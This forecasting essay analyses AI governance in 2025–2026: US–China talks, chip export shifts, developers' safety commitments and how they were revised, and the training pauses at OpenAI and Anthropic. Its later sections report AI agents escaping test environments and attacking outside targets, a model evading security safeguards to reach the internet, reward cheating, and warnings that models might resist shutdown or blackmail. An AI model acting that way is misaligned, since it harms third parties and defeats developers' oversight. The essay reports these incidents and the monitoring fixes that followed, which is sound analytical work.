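C is the hardest input for a forecaster, because states act on the cost they perceive. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived cost is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls, summits, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. An input that can change so much with an election is closer to a preference than a constraint. *The Selfish Moratorium*, the university's own summary from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, treats whether the conditions for a moratorium hold today as a separate question.

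### Washington and Beijing since September

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of frontier AI. He wanted American companies to coordinate first and the United States to seek an agreement with China on limits later, starting with narrow ones such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons. He also wanted to keep advanced chips out of China. According to the Indian Express, he argued that a wider American lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate. He also argued, by the same account, that American companies shouldn't slow down while Chinese ones carry on.

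The table gives this plan mixed support. If both governments put C at 2, equal states could keep to a pause if they trusted each other, but a leader with a 73 percent chance of winning could not, because the laggard would race regardless. With an 88 percent chance, the leader would do best to pause even while the laggard kept racing, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 15 percent to about 6. Sinha calls the essay a "Subversion document" for this reason, though the label doesn't account for Amodei's condition about not slowing alone. If both governments put C at 5, widening the lead would help more, because a pause that had depended on trust would become one that both sides preferred.

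Neither government seemed nearly that worried. Trump said the next day that America was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026)). In the model, this puts W at its maximum. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance. The state-backed newspaper Global Times dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026)).

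Beijing's reaction is weak evidence about how it would treat a pause on equal terms. Amodei asked China to accept limits some day and lose chips immediately, and almost any government that was behind would refuse that. Trump's answer is more informative, because he rejected a slowdown that would have left the American lead in place.

Less than two weeks later, Xi visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They also announced a regular dialogue, which they had first agreed on in May, but couldn't settle on its name. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one uses "AI". Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and American treasury secretary Scott Bessent led the first round in September,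 and officials scheduled the next for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

Before the presidents met again, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning to "harbor no illusions" about their differences. After the meeting, he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The agreement is broader than a 2024 understanding between Xi and Biden, which applied only to nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained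 how anyone would monitor it.

Trump's statements that month would have supported opposite forecasts. At the summit in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", and soon afterwards he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". The agreements form a clearer pattern. A warning channel and a promise about military decisions make accidental war less likely without requiring either country to give up chips or training time. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. He says America leads, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up.

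All this fits Preemption, in which both states race because they fear losing more than they fear disaster. It also fits Trust if neither state is confident that the other would pause too. The two cases call for different forecasts, because better verification could produce a pause in Trust but not in Preemption. Governments in Trust would probably be looking for ways to inspect each other's data centres. The announced agenda has been about incidents and testing methods, which is slight evidence for Preemption.

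A fourth meeting was due in Miami in December. Shortly before it, Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, said the United States was seeking "strategic stability" and was not trying to strangle China (The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026)). We expect the meeting to produce more detail on the warning channel, and perhaps a trade deal, but no limit on training. An agreed limit with inspections would be strong evidence that one or both leaders had changed their minds about the danger, since nothing in either country's position forces it to accept one.

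### Why American chip policy kept changing

Between April 2025 and November 2026, the same president restricted chip sales to China, relaxed the restriction twice, and then tightened the rules again. Either the constraints on the president or the president's preferences must have changed each time.

In July 2025, the need for Chinese rare-earth magnets probably constrained American policy on chip exports. China had limited exports of the magnets, which American car and weapons makers need, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said openly that permission to sell H20 chips to China was part of the deal over magnets.

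The H200 decision that December is harder to explain this way. The two countries had already agreed to a truce, so the pressure over magnets had eased, and Jensen Huang had been lobbying Trump for months. A president who disliked Huang or cared more about the American lead could have refused with few consequences.

In November 2026, the Shenzhen summit was evidently less of a constraint on new US limits than it looked. The Commerce Department announced a new rule before the summit, and the rule took effect on the day the two presidents met. A forecaster who looked at the diplomatic calendar would have expected no new limits until after the summit. Trump seemed to agree, saying on the day of the announcement that nobody would "want to insult China just before you get there". The two presidents still hugged when they met, and China's account of the meeting didn't mention chips.

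Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* connects the tightening with Huang's resignation a few days earlier. His scandal may have made it politically damaging to look lenient towards China, which would be a constraint in Papic's sense. Or it may have removed the person who had been talking the president out of tighter rules. Bessent had also complained about delays in restricting certain Nvidia chips, and blamed Lutnick's department. Bessent and Lutnick served the same president and faced the same situation with China, so the country's constraints can't explain why one wanted to act faster than the other.

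It is easy to find a constraint behind any decision after the fact. Explaining Washington's leniency in July 2025 by a shortage of magnets is easier to test fairly, because it also predicts leniency whenever magnets are short. In November 2026, China's rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025, but the United States tightened its rules, so the shortage didn't determine policy then, whatever its role in July 2025.

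Constraints better explain what never happened. Through all these reversals, Trump never let China buy Nvidia's best chips. He has suggested that China might get Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. He also never cut off trade with China. Within those limits, the preferences of a few people and who had influence with the president that month explain the direction and timing of each change better than constraints do.

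### Firms and states compared

| | Frontier developers | States |
|---|---|---|
| Relocation | Can move a head office or leave a market, at a cost | Cannot move |
| Dissolution | Can go bankrupt or lose their staff to a larger company within months | Have rarely disappeared since 1945 |
| Outside enforcement | Courts, regulators, lenders and suppliers can compel them | No court can compel a great power, though rivals can retaliate |
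| Power to change their own constraints | Can lobby, raise money and renegotiate contracts | Can rewrite laws, pay subsidies and close borders, but cannot change their location |
| Turnover of leaders | A board can dismiss a chief executive overnight, unless a founder controls the votes | American presidents serve fixed terms; Xi has had no term limit since 2018 |

The first row is the best argument that states are easier to predict. Because a state can't leave its position, its main interests tend to outlast its leaders. Biden began the chip controls in 2022, and Trump kept their core even though he reversed so much else. China has wanted to make its own advanced chips throughout. States also announce many of their decision dates in advance, such as elections and the expiry of the current trade truce on 10 January 2027. After the Republicans' losses in the November midterm elections, Wu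 Xinbo of Fudan University saw no change in Trump's basic approach to China, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). State media had reasons to publish that view, but that month's events are consistent with it.

Most of the other rows support the opposite conclusion. A government has far more room for error than a company and can persist in a mistake for years, so fewer of its choices are forced. It can also remove a constraint that a forecaster has just measured. The Commerce Department can rewrite an export rule in a week, whereas Anthropic can't cancel its contract with Amazon just because it has changed its mind. And only two states lead the race, which is too few for their individual oddities to average out.

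How much this matters depends on the question. A forecaster predicting when Moonshot will release Kimi K4 can be fairly sure that the US government won't give Chinese developers free access to the best chips by the summer of 2027, because no administration has allowed it since 2022. She should be much less sure whether the data centres that Moonshot rents will get their licences in February, because that could depend on who speaks to the president in January.

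## How much weight to give what developers say

President Trump lost nothing by making his remarks on AI in November 2026, and they supported opposite forecasts. Developers talk just as freely in interviews, but they also sign contracts and file documents that shareholders can sue over. Knowing what a company would lose if its statement proved false, and whether it could bear that loss, helps a forecaster decide how much the statement should change a forecast.

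### When words carry information

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can hold the speaker to it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still be informative if the speaker and listener want nearly the same thing.

Suppose a developer knows how long it will hold back its next model, and a regulator thinks any delay from 0 to 10 months is equally likely. The developer wants the regulator to expect one month more than the truth. If the regulator believed exact figures, the developer would always add a month, so the regulator ignores them. But the regulator can still believe a rough answer. The developer says "short" if the delay is under 3 months and "long" if it is over 3, and the regulator then expects 1.5 or 6.5 months. A developer with a delay of exactly 3 months would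 like the regulator to expect 4, which is equally far from 1.5 and 6.5, so it doesn't care which word it uses. If the delay is shorter or longer than 3 months, the developer does best by using the honest word.

If the developer wanted to exaggerate by 2.5 months or more, the regulator would learn nothing from what it said. Executives have some reason to be accurate when they tell customers when a feature will arrive, because customers will plan around the date. But when they describe the company's safety practices to legislators, they want the company to seem as careful as possible, however careful it actually is.

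A costly signal is a statement or act whose consequences would deter an actor who didn't mean it. The political scientist James Fearon described two ways to send one in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A government can sink costs by paying for something now, such as moving troops to a border. Or it can tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it backs down, for instance by making a public threat that voters will remember. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. He left open why real leaders sometimes bluff.

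Anthropic incurred a sunk cost when it delayed training its next model by six weeks in late 2026, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes. Spending on safety research is another sunk cost. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) cites the company's figure that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in a sample week in July, close to the 5 percent in Gan's race model. Sunk costs show what a company values today, but they can't stop it from changing its mind next month, so tied hands matter more for predicting what it will do then.

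A public commitment ties a company's hands only if somebody will punish the company for backing down. In Fearon's account, voters punish leaders who back down. Ordinary shareholders can't easily do the same at Anthropic, because the founders hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on normal matters, as thezvi explains. Staff may be better able to. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down about this reason, and says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. If he is right, Anthropic would lose some recruits by dropping the practice.

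### A ladder of statements

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, borrows a three-part test of accountability from political theory. Somebody must be able to see what an organisation does, demand reasons for it, and impose consequences. American regulation of medical devices does well on this test because the regulator reviews the evidence before a device is sold and can order a recall. Statements by AI developers range from failing all three parts to passing all three.

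| Statement | Example | Who can check it | What breaking it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | Sam Altman on advertising, 2024 | Anyone, but it rarely includes a date or a test | Some embarrassment |
| Blog post | Dario Amodei's essays on slowing down | Anyone, if it is specific enough | Embarrassment, and awkward questions from staff |
| Voluntary pledge | The 2023 White House commitments | Outside auditors, as far as companies disclose what they do | Bad press and an annoyed government |
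| Published safety policy | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Staff, the board and some outside reviewers | Lost trust, and resignations |
| Conditional commitment | A promise to delay if rivals do the same | Mostly the company, which judges its rivals | Nothing, if it decides that the condition isn't met |
| Statement to investors | Anthropic's prospectus | Regulators, and shareholders' lawyers | Damages, possibly in the billions |
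| Contract | Anthropic's minimum spending with Amazon | The other party | The money owed |
| Legal duty | The EU AI Act | The AI Office, which can demand documents and test models | A fine, or loss of the market |

The order is only approximate, and conditional commitments are the hardest to place. Suppose that waiting four months would cost a developer $400 million if its rivals carry on and $50 million if they wait too, and that breaking a promise would cost it $100 million in lost trust. The developer will break an unconditional promise to wait whenever its rivals carry on. It will keep a promise that applies only if they wait, so the conditional promise is easier to believe. But if there is only a 10 percent chance that the rivals will wait, a forecaster should expect the developer to wait only about one time in ten. (All these figures are illustrative.)

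Readers can also misjudge the legal force of published safety policies. California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) leaves compliance with that law to a separate framework. A forecaster should check which document contains an Anthropic promise before treating it as a legal duty.

#### What a prospectus is good for

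Anthropic filed its prospectus under the Securities Act of 1933, which lets people who buy shares in an offering sue the company over a materially false statement in the filing without proving intent to deceive. They can claim for losses below the offering price. If a false statement pushed the price $10 below that level, buyers of the 956 million shares in November's offering could together claim up to $9.6 billion. That is thousands of times the maximum penalty for a violation of California's AI law.

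This liability makes companies careful not to leave dangers out, but they seldom get into trouble for listing too many. Anthropic's filing describes risks on 93 of its 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX described its risks in about 38 pages. Anthropic's warnings that its models might resist shutdown or resort to blackmail protect it from lawsuits, so they are weak evidence of how worried its leaders are.

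Anthropic's prospectus is more useful for predicting its releases than Amodei's September essay on slowing down. Wang and Soni quote its statement that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models is "inherent to remaining at the frontier". Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that don't adopt them, and more than 80 percent of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports. A forecaster who had read only Amodei's essay might have expected a gap in releases, but Anthropic released a new Opus model ten days after the essay. This didn't break a promise, since Amodei had called for developers to slow down together.

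### How often promises come true elsewhere

Politicians keep more promises than their reputation suggests. In *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (2017), Robert Thomson and colleagues checked over 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. Parties that governed alone kept the most, with or without a parliamentary majority. In coalitions, a party was more likely to fulfil a pledge if it held the prime ministership or if a partner had made a similar pledge.

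Parties in coalitions are presumably as sincere as parties that govern alone, but they need other people's agreement to keep their promises. A developer with plenty of cash and a clear lead resembles a party that governs alone, while one that depends on a cloud provider, a few investors and its rivals' restraint is more like a junior coalition partner. A forecaster should expect the dependent developer to keep fewer of its promises, even if its leaders are just as honest.

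Companies' targets for reducing greenhouse gas emissions are a closer comparison, because most companies set them voluntarily. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (2025), Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu followed 1,041 companies whose targets came due in 2020. Of these, 633 met their targets, 88 missed them, and 320 stopped reporting on them, so outsiders could not tell whether those 320 had met theirs.

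The success rate is 88 percent (633 of 721) if those 320 are left out and 61 percent if they all failed. Companies earned better press and higher environmental ratings when they announced targets, but the researchers found no significant reaction from investors or the media when companies missed them. Most companies met their targets even though missing them had little apparent consequence, perhaps because many chose targets they expected to reach anyway.

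#### The White House commitments

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and public trust. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), an audit by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored these companies and Apple, which joined later, on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

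The audit measures how much of each promise an outsider can confirm, so these scores don't mean that companies broke about half of their promises. A company might guard its weights well but say little about it to avoid helping thieves. Outsiders can confirm very little about security, which leaves a forecaster with almost nothing to use there.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave no developer more than a C+ in December 2025, but it grades general safety practices and doesn't compare each company's actions with its own promises. The emissions study is therefore probably a better starting point for predicting whether a company will keep a voluntary AI pledge. If the pledge has a date and is within the company's control, a reasonable first guess is a 60 to 90 percent chance that the company will keep it. The guess should be much lower if keeping the pledge means giving up sales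 while rivals keep selling.

### Four positions that changed

When AI developers break a promise, they usually publish a new version of it, or a new plan, rather than say they are breaking it. The exact wording shows how much has changed.

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on pausing | May 2025: "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | February 2026: it will delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
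| OpenAI on safeguards | December 2023: it can release a model only if the remaining risk is "medium" or lower | April 2025: "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google on weapons | June 2018: it will not pursue "weapons or other technologies" meant mainly to injure people | February 2025: it will follow "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" |
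| OpenAI on advertising | May 2024: advertising is "a last resort" | January 2026: it will test advertisements in ChatGPT |

#### Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels required for more dangerous models. ASL-3, for example, is for models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. If safeguards fell behind, the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

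Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, of February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level have contained the risk and Anthropic has not yet done the same.

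The race models predicted this change, and Anthropic's reason for it is almost the same as the one in those models. Anthropic argues that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

But rivals weren't the only reason. In the post that introduced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) adds that its tests could no longer show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't prove that they were dangerous, and longer studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. Anthropic also blames slow government action, and quotes the research organisation RAND as saying that the strongest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible". A company without competitors would have had the same trouble with its tests, but it could have waited for the longer studies to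 finish.

Anthropic rewrote the policy before competition forced it to, and says the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". A forecaster who expected the promise to last until a rival cut corners would have predicted the change too late. California's law on safety frameworks may also have affected the timing, since it had taken effect less than eight weeks earlier and made some promises more expensive to break. That is only a guess, and Anthropic doesn't give the law as a reason.

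Critics disagree about how new the condition was. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, calls the move from an unconditional promise to a conditional one "massive". But a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Readers who relied on the main text had good reason to feel misled, but anyone who had read the footnote could have anticipated the change.

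Anthropic had made smaller retreats before. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without fully defining ASL-4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the current one did define the capabilities that would require ASL-4. Eight days before the release, Anthropic had also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders.

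The updates after February 2026 went in more than one direction. According to Anthropic's (2026) change log, version 3.1 clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but did not commit it to doing so. Version 3.2 made the policy easier to check by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors, request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

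#### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Under its 2025 clause, OpenAI would relax a requirement only after confirming that the risks had really changed, announcing the adjustment publicly, and checking that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In a podcast about slowing down AI, Rodriguez (2026) paraphrases the rule as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well." This captures the incentive but leaves out the conditions. The promise of a public announcement is useful to a forecaster because, if OpenAI keeps it, nobody will have to infer lower safeguards from a release.

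Because of competition, we should expect a clause like this from any developer with close rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic have different leaders and very different reputations for caution, but within a year of each other both made part of their safety promises depend on what rivals do. Their shared competitive position explains this better than their leaders' personalities do.

#### Google and weapons

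Google pledged in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, after thousands of employees objected to its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Its staff were probably the binding constraint at the time, because Google needed its engineers and could easily do without the contract.

By 2025 both sides of that comparison had changed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all opened their models to military or intelligence customers, so keeping the pledge now meant leaving a growing market to rivals. Google had also dismissed dozens of employees in 2024 after protests against a contract with the Israeli government, a sign that it feared its staff less. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, and his colleague James Manyika gave a different explanation, writing that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. Both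 explanations predict the same decision, so we can't tell from the decision which one mattered more.

#### OpenAI and advertising

In 2024, Altman said that he found the combination of advertising and AI uniquely unsettling and regarded advertising as a last resort. This was a preference rather than a promise, and "last resort" implies that he would use advertising if he had to. OpenAI later expected to burn cash for years, and most ChatGPT users paid nothing. A forecaster who knew this could have given advertising a high probability despite Altman's distaste. OpenAI's stated reason for advertising was that it would give more people access to AI, which is compatible with needing the money.

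Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep advertisements out of Claude. It would lose far less than OpenAI by forgoing them, because most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use. The promise is therefore weak evidence of whether Anthropic's leaders dislike advertising more than OpenAI's Sam Altman does.

Competition or money predicted the direction of all four changes. But these changes are well known because they were reversals, so they can't show how often developers keep their word.

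### Promises that developers kept

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, as its policy required. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, and in February 2026 it published one for Opus 4.6. It also aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal system at least as good at finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme. It finished in October 2026, nearly three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). In September 2026 it promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of employees, and Amodei writes that this has begun.

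OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as a high biological risk in July 2025 and added the safeguards its framework called for, although it had no definite proof that the agent was that dangerous. The next month, after two postponements, it released the open-weight models it had announced in March.

Companies graded much of this themselves, and a company that sets its own goals can choose easy ones. But Anthropic has sometimes reported its own failures. In 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of other rounds. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying the old schedule led to rushed work. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi credits the company for its safeguards and for the laws its policy inspired, but complains that its requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient".

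Most of the promises that developers kept were cheap compared with their revenue, and no rival could make them more expensive. Anthropic says that it introduced ASL-3 safeguards "at reasonable costs". Keeping the promises that developers rewrote would have reduced their sales or slowed them down for as long as others carried on. This pattern suggests that constraints are the better predictor, but intentions may still matter. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms was expensive, and so was its six-week delay. Amodei says that the company has given up revenue or part of its lead many times for its mission. Expensive promises that a company keeps are the best evidence of its leaders' intentions, because a company that cared only about money would have broken them.

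### What an escape clause gives away

A company usually wants its promises to look firm. An exception makes a promise look weaker, so the company has a reason to include one only if it thinks it may need to use it. The company also knows more than outsiders about its cash, its next model and its rivals. A specific escape clause is therefore good evidence of which constraint the company expects to bind.

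Anthropic's condition about having a lead and OpenAI's clause about unsafe rivals both point to competition. Altman's phrase "last resort" points to money. When Anthropic set its goal for finding weaknesses in its filters, it said it had only "moderate confidence" because this was a research problem, which points to technical difficulty.

The White House commitments would last only until regulation covered the same issues. In the July 2023 version, the promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than the industry's frontier at the time, so a company that stayed behind the leaders could release new models without triggering them. Google's weapons pledge had no exceptions. When keeping the pledge became expensive, Google had to delete it, and the deletion drew wide attention.

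Some exceptions carry little information because lawyers add phrases such as "subject to change" to almost everything. A company may also fail to foresee the constraint that eventually binds it. Obsolete's report shows that, by replacing the whole document, a company can drop even a promise that had no escape clause.

When a promise contains a specific condition, the forecaster can ask whether that condition will hold on the date she cares about, which is a better question than whether the company is sincere. Anthropic's promise to delay while it leads applies only if it has, or is about to have, a model that could double the pace of AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In November 2026 it warned investors that it might imminently meet its definition of such progress, so the first requirement may soon be met. The second is much less likely to be met because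 OpenAI and Google are so close behind. The promise should therefore hardly lower the forecast probability of a release in early 2027. If both rivals fell a year behind, it would deserve a lot of weight.

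## Checking the method against 2025 and 2026

Before the summer of 2026, several people took forecasting from constraints to its limit and claimed that competition would keep any frontier developer from slowing down, whatever its leaders believed. OpenAI and Anthropic then each slowed down more than once, so the claim was too strong. But the slowdowns were short and both companies kept selling their models throughout, so a forecaster still has to work out how much of the claim is true.

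### Forecasts that nobody would slow down

By mid-2024, critics of the AI companies were arguing that only profit-maximisers can stay at the frontier. A developer needs more money and computing power than it can supply itself. The investors and cloud companies that provide them expect a return, and would back another developer if they thought this one might withhold an expensive model on moral grounds. Even a developer that cares mostly about safety then has to behave like one that cares only about profit. These critics expected developers to discard their safety policies as soon as they became inconvenient.

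Amodei described the same pressure from inside Anthropic. He said in 2025 that pausing the technology was impossible because rival countries would carry on and investors with trillions of dollars opposed even a slight slowdown.

A harsher version circulated early in 2026, while Anthropic was arguing with the Pentagon. It predicted that although developers do a lot of safety work and many of their staff are sincere, they would bend or drop any of this work that seriously slowed them down. By its own test, the theory would be weakened if Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business at great cost and still remained at the frontier. That is roughly what happened, although the cost turned out to be small compared with Anthropic's growth.

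On 2 August, Pethokoukis (2026) wrote in *⏩ FP! Week In Review #43* that he didn't expect "profit-seeking companies to act on their own" unless the government took the lead. But he also wondered whether warnings from chief executives, a recent hack and more open letters might produce a slowdown. OpenAI announced its first pause sixteen days later.

Pethokoukis's forecast is easier to refute than the 2024 argument. It was wrong if any company chose to slow down, even for two weeks. The 2024 argument fails only if a developer accepts a loss that its investors would object to, and a two-week pause may not cost that much.

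### Mythos and the summer pauses

Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos model from February to June 2026. In April it called the model too dangerous for the public, and an unauthorised group got access to it on the day of the announcement, according to the technology blog Tech Trenches. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. If he is right, no other slowdown that year set a developer back as far.

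Anthropic kept selling its other models in the meantime. It was short of compute that spring and might have struggled to serve everyone who wanted Mythos, so a forecaster outside the company can't tell how much of the four months was due to caution and how much to a lack of chips.

The next slowdowns followed that summer's escapes by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also moved resources to safety work. The pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Models trained this way sometimes find they can earn the reward by cheating or doing harm.

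Two weeks later Anthropic said it had paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks, also because of problems with reinforcement learning. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes both companies' fixes. OpenAI built monitoring tools that alert its staff within 30 minutes and pause the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks attempts to escape from a test, and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters.

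Even a company that cared only about profit might have paused in August. Agents that attack other companies can bring lawsuits, investigations and worried customers, and a two-week pause to fix the problem could easily cost less than a second attack. Staff were another constraint. Before the pauses, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed a letter in which they asked the American government to help build a way to slow frontier AI if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours, and some people in the industry credited it with the pauses.

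OpenAI paused again in September, delaying training of its most powerful models after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). The company set no date for resuming, but said it would do so when it was confident in its new safeguards.

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. According to Reuters' account of the story, the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI gave up the extra sales from a new model, but it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. By late October thezvi was already anticipating version 6.2, so few people seem to have thought OpenAI would stop competing.

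Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions. Ad hoc decisions are also a problem for forecasting, because each of these pauses followed a particular failure and nobody could have predicted its date.

### Amodei's essays and the delay of pretraining

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He still thought a 2023 open letter calling for a pause had been premature, because models then couldn't deceive anyone or act as coherent agents. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) identifies the two developments that changed his mind: AI systems across the industry had started to help build their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had given them.

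Alberto explains in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the essay called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies and, later, coordination with China. The evaluators were the only part Anthropic promised to carry out on its own. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal, but after Trump and China rejected it, Alberto concluded that "it ain't happening".

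In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, before reinforcement learning. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his reasons, which were better protection for the new model's weights and better alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend). He said that no incident had prompted the decision. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

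Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* adds that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

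Amodei announced a second limit as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research that makes later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The rule is a small step against recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models with less and less human involvement. Amodei asked Congress to impose a similar wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer.

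#### What the delay cost

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates how far these steps would set back dangerous AI. His median estimate for the six-week delay is only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because the delay postpones one large training run while researchers keep improving the methods that run will use.

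| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges. The second row assumes the wait applies to every small improvement in a model, an assumption Lifland calls generous.

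Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, since a company that releases its next model six weeks late can lose customers even if the world reaches dangerous capabilities only two or three days later.

The money involved was small for Anthropic. If its next model would add $2 billion a month to sales (an illustrative figure), waiting six weeks would cost about $3 billion, or between 1 and 2 percent of the $211 billion Anthropic had after its share sale. Because Anthropic could afford to wait and its founders control the votes, it had more than one viable action.

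#### What rivals did in the same weeks

Google did not slow down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them leads a ranking of coding agents. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

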